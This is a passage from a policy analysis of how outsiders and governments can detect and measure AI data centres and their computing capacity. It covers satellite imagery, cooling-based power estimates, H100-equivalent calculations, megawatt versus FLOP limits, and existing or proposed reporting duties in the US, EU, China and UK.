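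The Memphis images also helped to estimate the site's grid supply, but only when combined with the local utility's records. The utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists found a third, about as large as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it had a similar capacity. That matches the utility's own figure, but it is a weak test of the method because the utility had announced the extra 150 MW five months before the image was taken.

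### How much of the world's computing have outsiders found?

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Across that interval, the share missing from the database ranges from about a fifth to more than two-thirds. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales.

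*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 15%. The paper, from the Existential Risk Observatory, examines whether governments could enforce an international agreement on AI. Its 15% almost certainly dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI launched the database with 13 American sites. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered. By 4 August 2026 the database covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. The paper seems to combine the old percentage with a newer world total of 20.2 million chips, of which 2.5 million would be only 12%.

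Coverage therefore tripled in a little over a year, even as the world total grew. This is good evidence that outsiders could have found many of the missing sites earlier if they had looked. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, so a site missing from the database isn't necessarily hard to see. Most of the searches began with a written lead, so the 46% figure doesn't measure how well satellites find data centres.

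Sales records are another way to look for missing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips with no known owner. Those chips are probably scattered among many small buyers. But if each is about as powerful as an H100, a million of them would match the whole of Stargate Abilene, so sales records alone can't rule out an unlisted site of that size. Even when the owner is known, the chips may be in any of dozens of buildings.

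### How detection weakens with size

A gigawatt campus is easy to spot once someone has a lead, but smaller sites have less distinctive equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Computing capacity | Power | Likely cooling equipment | How common it is on American commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² |
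| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of the floor space |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, and a bank of cooling towers beside such a small building would look odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could have the same chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can still find most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

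Their main evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which judges whether a building is a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are very little evidence. A program that could recognise half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis, so it does not independently confirm Clymer's result.

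The reasoning about cooling towers also has a weakness. A 10 MW site could presumably use air-cooled chillers instead, as Stargate Abilene does at about a hundred times the size. It would then have no towers for observers to spot, although it would need an unusually large number of chillers for such a small building.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method mainly to sites of at least 50–100 MW, and doubts that analysts can find even those without a lead. Searches can produce false alarms as well as misses. In a country with 100,000 large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would leave investigators with 1,000 buildings to check that weren't data centres.

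Electricity records might narrow the search if utilities shared them, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings don't. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 such cryptocurrency mines. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study the data-centre industry, estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An agency could work through a list of customers with steady loads above 10 MW, but lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would add far too many ordinary customers.

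Missing a 10 MW site matters less for the largest training runs than for other uses. Even at their theoretical peak, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost ten months to do the computing that went into Grok 4. But better chips will do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Omaha site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW two years later. At those ratios, 10 MW of IT power would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents in 2026 and 23,000 in 2028. If the detection limit stayed at 10 MW, almost three times as much computing could go unnoticed at each site.

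These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If an operator is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### What images leave out

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pilz and Heim argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, even at known sites. They said analysts can't easily tell from the images how many chips a site has, which type they are or how much power they use.

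Later work has weakened their objection about power. Epoch AI can usually estimate a site's IT power to within a factor of 1.4, mostly by measuring its cooling equipment. However, this shows how much power the site could draw, not how much it is drawing, because an analyst can count the fans without knowing how fast they are turning.

Images of a data centre don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI generally infers the type of chip from records of what the owner has bought, then calculates the number of chips from the estimated power. If the owner had installed an older generation than Epoch AI assumed, the image would look the same and the estimate of computing capacity would be too high.

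Outsiders can learn even less from images about who uses the chips. Cloud companies often keep their contracts with AI developers secret. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the chips at Google's Omaha site, but marks the entry "speculative" even though Google owns the chips.

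## How much computing capacity do power and cooling reveal?

Outsiders can count a data centre's cooling units but not its chips. Epoch AI therefore uses the outdoor equipment to estimate power and then computing capacity, making an assumption at each step about something it can't see. Its power estimates are usually correct to within a factor of 1.4, but a wrong assumption about the chips can cause a larger error in the estimate of computing capacity.

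### From cooling units to H100-equivalents

The first step is to estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove. Epoch AI used manufacturers' specifications to fit separate formulas for chillers and cooling towers. These predict a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area.

The cooling system has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as the computers, so its capacity lies between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI divides cooling capacity by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power. The table shows the full calculation for a one-gigawatt facility.

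| Result | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | Capacity per unit × number of units | 1.667 MW × 550 ≈ 917 MW |
| IT power | Cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead | 917 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 833 MW |
| Facility power | IT power × peak PUE | 833 MW × 1.2 ≈ 1,000 MW |
| Number of chips | IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead) | 833 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 399,000 |
| Peak performance | Number of chips × FLOP/s per chip | 399,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
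| H100-equivalents | Peak performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) | About 1,010,000 |

The 550 chillers and the cooling overhead of 1.1 are invented figures, chosen so that the facility's total power is 1 GW. Someone who knew the facility's power from a permit could divide it by the peak PUE to get the power of the IT equipment, without using the cooling to estimate it.

The example uses Epoch AI's default peak PUE for hyperscalers. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for other companies, which would leave 714 MW of the same gigawatt for IT and support about 864,000 H100-equivalents, 14% fewer than in the example. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 20.4 GW of facility power and 15.7 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3.

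The factor of 1.74 combines two overheads. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside those servers. With both included, a chip rated at 1,200 W accounts for about 2,090 W of IT power. Both estimates come largely from one design, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. With the server overhead alone, a rack of 72 chips would draw about 132 kW, within the 125–135 kW that Supermicro gives for this rack.

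To find how long a training run would take, we also need the utilisation, the share of peak performance that the run achieves. At 40%, the example site would do about 8.0 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (8.0 × 10²⁰) ≈ 125,000 seconds,

or about 35 hours. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about a week.

### Checking the chip figures

Using chip makers' data sheets for this calculation can overstate computing capacity. NVIDIA lists the GB200 rack at 720 petaFLOP/s (720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in 8-bit arithmetic, or 10 petaFLOP/s for each of its 72 chips. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a regular pattern. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity, so the relevant figure is half as large, at 5 petaFLOP/s per chip. SemiAnalysis also gives 5 petaFLOP/s without sparsity,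 and lists the chip's rated power as 1,200 W.

The same correction applies to the H100. NVIDIA's data sheet gives 3.958 petaFLOP/s for the faster of two versions, and half of that is the 1.979 petaFLOP/s used to define an H100-equivalent. Halving one chip's figure but not the other's would make the comparison wrong by a factor of two.

Chip names are also ambiguous. A "GB200" is strictly a module with two GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean single GPUs when they mention, for example, 50,000 GB200 chips. Reading that figure as modules would double the estimated number of GPUs.

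### The same power with different chips

Only the chip changes in the next table; IT power stays at 833 MW and the overhead at 1.74. The GB300's 1,400 W rating comes from Lockwood, and NVIDIA lists the same 8-bit performance for the GB300 rack as for the GB200 rack.

| Chip | Rated power | Peak 8-bit performance | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.979 petaFLOP/s | 684,000 | 684,000 | 51 hours |
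| GB200 | 1,200 W | 5 petaFLOP/s | 399,000 | 1,010,000 | 35 hours |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 5 petaFLOP/s | 342,000 | 864,000 | 41 hours |

The H100 row probably overstates the number of chips. NVIDIA's air-cooled racks draw over 40 kW with 32 H100s each, and at that rate 833 MW would support at most about 585,000 of them.

The estimate in the GB300 row is probably too low. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a filing by the site's owner gives 210 MW for 110,000 GB200 chips and 220 MW for the same number of GB300s, an increase of 5%. With the IT overhead added, each GB300 needs 2.28 kW, and 833 MW would support about 920,000 H100-equivalents. Even at that figure, the GB300 does slightly less 8-bit computing per watt than the GB200. It does better in 4-bit arithmetic, where NVIDIA's figures without sparsity rise from 720 to 1,080 petaFLOP/s per rack, an increase of half. Many companies run finished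 models at 4-bit precision, but H100-equivalents don't count this gain.

Computing capacity per megawatt varies more between chip makers. Stargate Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. The site in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who measured Horinger's power perfectly but assumed it held NVIDIA chips would overstate its computing capacity by a factor of 2.6.

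Epoch AI reduces this risk by inferring chip types from ownership records. It assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. The method can become circular, because some of the ownership figures come from Epoch AI's own analysis of data centres. For example, its figures for xAI's chips come from its study of xAI's sites. Epoch AI says it infers chip types only from ownership data that are independent of this analysis.

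### How accurate are the estimates?

The closest match is at Google's site in Omaha, where the model predicted a capacity of 210.5 MW for one building's cooling towers. That is less than 1% below the 211.7 MW calculated from the water flow in the permit using standard industry conversions.

This is a good test of the first step only. Epoch AI puts the IT power of each Omaha building at 79 MW, a little over a third of the tower capacity. Spare towers may explain part of the gap, but measuring the towers accurately did not show how much power the computers could use.

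For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. At that figure, the eight buildings would draw 1,176 MW, so Abilene is a gigawatt site by facility power, though not by IT power.

Oracle, which owns the chips there, told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings had been delivered and represented 618 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that the builder Crusoe had reported earlier. Dividing 147 MW by 103 MW gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4. This agreement supports the default, but it supports the cooling model less strongly because both 103 MW figures came from companies.

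Colossus 2 allows a more direct comparison. In September 2025 its 121 chillers appeared able to support about 200 MW. The owner's filing gives 210 MW of "compute power" for the first group of chips, which Epoch AI thinks covers the AI servers alone. If so, IT overhead raises the total to 239 MW, and the chiller estimate was 16% too low. If the 210 MW already includes that overhead, the estimate was only 5% too low. In June 2026 the cooling estimate was 850 MW, about 10% below the 946 MW that Epoch AI derived from the filing.

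The method is still useful for checking large claims, despite errors of this size. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at the site. Even 1.4 times that figure would have been less than half a gigawatt.

The method can also fail badly when cooling equipment is misidentified. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which can look similar from above but remove much more heat per fan. The model's estimate was 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size, and Epoch AI later identified the equipment correctly. A similar mistake that made a 100 MW building look like a 200 MW one might have gone unnoticed.

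Epoch AI has found independent figures for actual cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. Where it had some other reference, such as a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, its early errors were larger, and it adjusted its model using some of the same reference data, which usually makes a model fit those data better than it fits new sites. Manufacturers' specifications also suggest that a cooling unit's capacity could be between half and twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

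For the one-gigawatt example, Epoch AI's error range of a factor of 1.4 gives an IT power of 595 to 1,167 MW. That corresponds to 720,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which would take between 25 and 49 hours to do 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI believes 80% of its estimates fall within that range, which would leave about 20 of the 99 sites with larger errors. The range covers only errors in the power estimate, so any mistake about the type of chip would be additional.

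### What the estimate leaves out

We can't tell who is using a site from its computing capacity. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, but we can't work out how they divide the capacity from the site's cooling or power. One of them could do 10²⁶ operations in about four days with a third of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that the site had in August 2026. The uncertainty is greater in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia, says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

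The estimate also can't separate training from inference, since the same chips do both, and it measures inference poorly. How fast a chip can serve a model depends heavily on its memory and its links to other chips, as well as its FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which models carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who counted H100-equivalents would therefore underestimate the growth in how many AI agents could run at once.

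Utilisation, or how busy the chips are, is a separate unknown. Even a site's actual power use doesn't measure useful work, because chips waiting for data still draw some power. If utilisation in the example were 20% instead of 40%, the run would take 70 hours. Meters inside the site could measure its power use, but much of the uncertainty about utilisation would remain.

Power estimates are more reliable for showing what a site cannot do. Even at their theoretical peak, GB200 chips on 1 MW of IT power would need about 16 months to do 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who trusted the power figure and knew that no better chips were available could rule out a 1 MW site as the sole location of a quick frontier training run.

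### Limits in megawatts and limits in FLOP

A limit in megawatts applies to a site and restricts how fast it can compute. A limit in FLOP can apply to a model, by counting all the operations used to train it. The two are related by

training FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time in seconds.

Total computation depends on running time as well as power, so a small site can do a large training run if it runs for long enough. With GB200 chips at 40% utilisation, 10 MW of IT power would reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months. To keep a site below that total for a whole year, a government would have to limit its IT power to about 3.3 MW. Many ordinary data centres are larger than that, so the limit would need an exemption for sites without AI chips, and someone would have to check that exempt sites had none.

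The limit also has to specify whether it applies to the whole facility's power or only to the power used for computing. A site allowed 100 MW of facility power has 83 MW for computing at a peak PUE of 1.2, but only 71 MW at 1.4.

A fixed limit in megawatts also allows more computing as chips improve. Google's Omaha site is a good example because Epoch AI lists the same IT power, 79 MW, for every building. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed 40% utilisation.

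| Omaha building | Starts operating | H100-equivalents | Days to do 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 37 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 30 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 13 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 5 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 4 |

Computing capacity per building has already risen 2.8-fold in about two years. The projected tenfold rise by 2028 is much less certain because it depends on Google finishing two more buildings on time and filling them with chips as good as Epoch AI expects.

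The records for the largest sites suggest a slower improvement. Epoch AI found that their IT power doubled every ten months and their computing capacity every seven, which implies that computing per megawatt grows by about 43% a year. At that rate, a fixed power limit would allow twice as much computing after two years and about six times as much after five. A government that wanted to hold computing constant would have to lower the limit by about 30% every year. Both trends rest on only about two years of data, though. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months over an earlier period because they used both more chips and better ones, but only the better chips would help a company whose power was fixed.

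An automatic reduction could also be unfair or wrong in some years, because some new chips, such as the GB300, are not more efficient by this measure. Epoch AI also projects that a building under construction at Horinger will add 135 MW in February 2028 but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, fewer per megawatt than the site has now. A limit of 100 MW of IT power would allow about 124,000 H100-equivalents with Abilene's chips and 48,000 with Horinger's, so China would have reason to object to an international agreement that set the same megawatt limit for everyone.

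A fixed FLOP threshold stays at the same amount of computing when chips improve, and it covers more models over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Training Grok 4 took five times a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and at that rate a leading model a year later would take 25 times the threshold. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models below the threshold.

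The main practical drawback of a FLOP threshold is that outsiders can't observe a particular model's total FLOP, so a regulator would depend on the developer's records. Outsiders can estimate a site's power in megawatts, but a site whose cooling equipment suggested 130 MW might still be within a 100 MW limit.

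## What must operators already report?

Outsiders have to estimate a site's power and infer its chips, but the operator knows both exactly. Operators already report some of this information to public bodies, mostly those that deal with air, water, taxes or the grid. These bodies have little reason to ask which chips are inside or what they compute.

### Records that a large site creates

A gigawatt campus needs permission or service from many offices before it opens, and each office keeps a file on it. The table shows the usual pattern in the US, though rules differ between states and counties.

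| Record | Who holds it | Is it public? | What it shows about computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Usually, with the application | Number and size of generators or turbines, a rough guide to peak power |
| Water permits | Water utility and state environmental agency | Discharge permits usually; supply contracts often not | Type and scale of cooling |
| Building permit | City or county | Usually, sometimes without detailed drawings | Floor area, number of buildings and timing |
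| Utility load study | Utility and grid operator | Rarely | Maximum demand and when the site needs it |
| Tax agreement | City, county or state | Usually by the time officials vote, sometimes under a code name | Promised investment, sometimes including servers |
| Grid registration | Grid operator or reliability body | Depends on the scheme | Size, location and electrical behaviour |

Air permits are often the most useful public record because the US Clean Air Act doesn't let companies keep emissions data secret. Tax agreements can give more direct evidence about computing hardware when they state how much a company has promised to spend on servers and networking. In Epoch AI's cost model, this equipment costs $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so each $1 billion promised would correspond to about 38 MW. Many agreements give only one total for buildings and equipment, which makes the estimate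 much rougher.

The load study has the most detail about power. According to McEntush, planners simulate the failure of a transformer, for example, and then the loss of a line or generator as well. They need to know how much power the site will draw and how it will respond to a disturbance, but not whether its computers are training a model or storing photographs.

### Registration for grid reliability

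The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, and FERC approves those that apply in the United States. NERC keeps a registry of the companies that must follow the standards. The registry has traditionally covered companies that own or run power plants and networks, not their customers.

NERC has proposed standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). To enforce them, NERC would need to register the companies responsible for those sites. The register would cover almost any gigawatt campus on the grid, but perhaps not one powered entirely by its own gas turbines.

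These thresholds need confirmation because the article is a second-hand summary with at least one apparent error. It reports that FERC has approved a registry of large loads that covers PJM, but according to The Vanguard USA, PJM asked for its registry only on 16 November and requested a decision within 120 days.

### Energy reporting in the European Union

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to file an annual energy report on each data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, about as much as four GB200 racks draw. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each 15 May for the previous calendar year, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*.

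Operators must report data on energy and sustainability, computing equipment, and data traffic, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European industry association EUDCA. The energy data include installed IT power and total consumption. For equipment, operators report the general capacity of their servers and storage, not the number or type of AI chips. The European Commission designed the scheme to support planning and assess sustainability, and neither purpose requires a count of GPUs.

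Compliance was poor in the first reporting round. About 770 sites took part, roughly 36% of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The missing sites may be mostly small, but we can't tell from the count alone.

The public sees even less, since the European Commission publishes combined figures on an online dashboard. In September 2026 it adopted a regulation that would also give each reporting site a public label by August 2027, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. The label would grade PUE from A (1.15 or less) to G (more than 1.9), according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings*. A site's total electricity use would stay confidential, and sites that serve only defence and civil protection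 don't have to report, according to the Greek trade outlet InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

PUE can't be used to work out a site's size, because a 1 MW site and a 1 GW site can have the same value. But PUE could improve estimates based on permits or satellite images. A reported annual PUE isn't the same as peak PUE, but it would show whether Epoch AI's default of 1.2 or 1.4 suited a site better.

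### The American energy survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, doesn't yet measure data centres separately. Its utility surveys generally classify customers as residential, commercial, industrial or transport, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*.

In March 2026 the EIA began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area. It asked 196 companies to report on at least one data centre each (EIA, 2026). The agency told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it planned a mandatory survey to follow, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

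The EIA proposed a national energy survey of data centres on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would begin in 2027 and cover every data centre with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours. Its notice doesn't list the questions or make clear whether companies must answer them. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

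The EIA would publish only combined figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. The law also lets agencies use individual answers only for statistical purposes unless the respondent agrees otherwise, so the EIA couldn't give a site's report to an AI regulator for enforcement. Even a mandatory survey would therefore help a regulator mainly by improving national totals.

Congress is considering broader duties. One infrastructure bill would have the EIA measure data-centre electricity use through its existing utility survey. Grist reported in mid-November that the bill was still before the Senate. 商傳媒 reported that Congress passed it on 1 December, but that claim also needs confirmation, given the other apparent error in the article.

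Two more bills would cover individual sites:

- The Data Center Oversight Act would make operators disclose their ownership, energy and water use, and any nondisclosure agreements with officials. The EIA would publish the information, and companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*.
- The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from AI sites above 50 MW. The agency would publish them without confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

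The second bill applies only to sites that house AI training, inference or deployment, so the government would learn that a site does AI work just from receiving a report on it. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### Why Texas got answers

Texas shows how much response rates can depend on what an authority can withhold. McEntush writes that by June 2026 only 28 of 377 companies, or about 7%, had answered a state survey on their resource use. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) also reports that developers had failed to answer state surveys about water, and that the governor ordered the Texas Water Development Board to penalise them. It doesn't give a response rate, so the exact figure comes only from McEntush.

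ERCOT's later audit got answers from 95% of projects. It covered 247 projects of at least 75 MW and 214 between 25 and 75 MW. It had more than 250 questions, including some on cooling, finances and ownership, but none of its nine sections was devoted to chips or computing work.

The two response rates aren't strictly comparable, because one counts companies and the other counts projects, but they probably differ because the state had stopped approving large grid connections until the audit was complete. Developers had ignored questions about water, but they answered a much longer questionnaire when their power supply depended on doing so.

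KEDT reported that ERCOT offered to publish each site's county instead of its GPS coordinates because so few developers would let the public see their answers. ERCOT refused to let developers choose which of their other answers to release.

### Comparable duties in China and the UK

China's Energy Conservation Law requires organisations that use the energy equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year to report their energy use to the authorities. At the official conversion rate for electricity, this threshold is about 81 gigawatt-hours a year, or an average draw of 9.3 MW. A large AI site would easily exceed it.

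The UK requires large companies to publish their total energy use in their annual reports, but not the energy use of each data centre. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would require operators of most data centres of 1 MW or more to report serious security incidents. Neither duty would give officials a count of AI chips.

### Reconstructing the electricity use of 403 sites

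Without site reports, researchers have to estimate even basic electricity figures. A Harvard-led team published such an estimate for American hyperscale data centres in November 2026, covering May 2024 to April 2025. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), describes the method.

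They started with 675 sites from a commercial data provider and checked them against satellite images and OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. They had enough information to keep 403. For six of these, they didn't know the power capacity, so they trained a statistical model to predict it from floor area, climate and grid region. They then calculated

annual electricity = power capacity × hours in a year × average load,

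where average load is the share of its capacity that a site typically draws. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW. With an average load of 58%, the total is

403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 TWh.

The researchers couldn't observe the load, so they also tried values of 48%, 66.3% and 70%. The results ranged from 68 to 99 TWh. Every utility that supplies one of these sites meters the site's actual consumption, and those readings would remove most of this uncertainty.

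Another problem is that the data omit some sites. Guidi and colleagues estimate that their sample accounts for 56–82% of the electricity used by American hyperscale sites. The study also leaves out data centres that run on their own off-grid gas plants, according to TechRadar's *So much for green AI*.

Virginia figures also suggest an undercount. The study's 142 sites there used electricity equal to 15.5% of the state's sales, while Dominion Energy has estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025, according to Grist. Dominion's figure covers a later year, a smaller area and more kinds of data centre, which could explain much of the gap.

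The researchers also couldn't separate AI from other computing, because companies don't disclose what each site does. Even a perfect total therefore wouldn't have shown a regulator which of the 403 sites were training models.

### The order that covered computing clusters

The United States briefly had a reporting duty designed for AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Developers also had to report on the training, security and safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

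The order's initial threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, with the machines in a single data centre and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. At the GB200's 8-bit speed, this would take

10²⁰ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁵) = 20,000 chips,

or about 42 MW of IT power with server and IT overheads included. The order didn't specify the precision of the arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the chips run at half that speed, and the threshold would be about 84 MW. The duty would therefore have covered roughly the same sites as a 50 MW power rule, but it would have gathered information about computing as well as location.

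In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to require the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the regulation. The order and the proposed regulation both relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. A later president could try to use the same power without a new law, as long as Congress kept that act in force.

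The EU's AI Act requires reporting on models rather than data centres. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to keep records of the computing and energy used in training. The act doesn't create a register of training sites.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

Compute providers, which rent out chips, have to know who is using them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should keep records of their largest AI customers and give regulators some of the information. It compares these duties to those of banks, which verify customers' identities to prevent money laundering, and airlines, which keep passenger records.

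Providers already have billing data and basic technical information about how customers use the hardware. Suppose that a customer rents 50,000 GB200 chips for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, they would do

50,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations,

enough to exceed the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110. An electricity meter would show only that the chips had used about 100 MW for a month. The provider would also know who had rented them, and could probably tell from the way they were running whether the work was large-scale training or inference.

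Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers can't check details such as the training data without access to the customer's code and data. Customers might also disguise their work or move it to a country with weaker rules. Some developers own their data centres, so they have no outside provider to report on them. The paper proposes applying the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, but the records would then come from the companies themselves.

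Executive Order 14110 included a narrower version of this idea, calling for American providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers whose computing use reached the frontier threshold.

The table compares what each scheme would tell the authority that receives its reports.

| Information | EU energy reports | EIA's proposed survey | Texas audit | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Customer records (proposed) |
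|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Yes | Energy use and design capacity | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Location | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes | Provider knows it |
| Owner | Yes | Likely | Yes | Company with the cluster | Provider knows it |
| Chips | General server capacity only | Not settled | No dedicated section | Total computing power | Type, number and hours used |
| Main users | No | Not settled | No dedicated section | Developers of the largest models | Yes |
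| Type of work | No | Not settled | No dedicated section | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Broad type, such as training or inference |

The energy schemes collect little of the information in the last three rows. Some energy-policy proposals could help fill the gap, though they don't mention AI governance. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (Omaar and Pasricha, 2026) argues that electricity totals can't distinguish an inefficient data centre from a productive one. It calls for federal agencies to develop measures of the energy used per unit of computing work. If an operator reported that figure along with its total energy use, anyone with both numbers could calculate how much computing work the site had done.

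### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies object that detailed reports would expose their plans to competitors. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, told Texas Public Radio that developers would find the Texas questions on finances and ownership "very, very intrusive", and that some might build elsewhere. Kearney reported for Reuters that the EIA stopped an emergency survey of cryptocurrency mines in 2024 after two companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

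Secrecy is useful before construction because landowners might raise their prices if they knew the buyer. It matters much less once a gigawatt campus is built. Epoch AI already publishes the location and estimated power of dozens of such sites, so a competitor would learn little from an official power figure. Chip counts and rental terms are more sensitive, but a regulator could collect them without publishing them, as the EU does with most of its energy data.

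Security is a stronger reason to limit publication than to avoid reporting. Hiding the coordinates of a site that satellites can photograph does little to protect it, but publishing plans of its electrical system could help an attacker choose what to damage. A central database of chips, users and power supplies would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. An agency could reduce that risk by collecting only what it needs and keeping the electrical plans separate from customer records.

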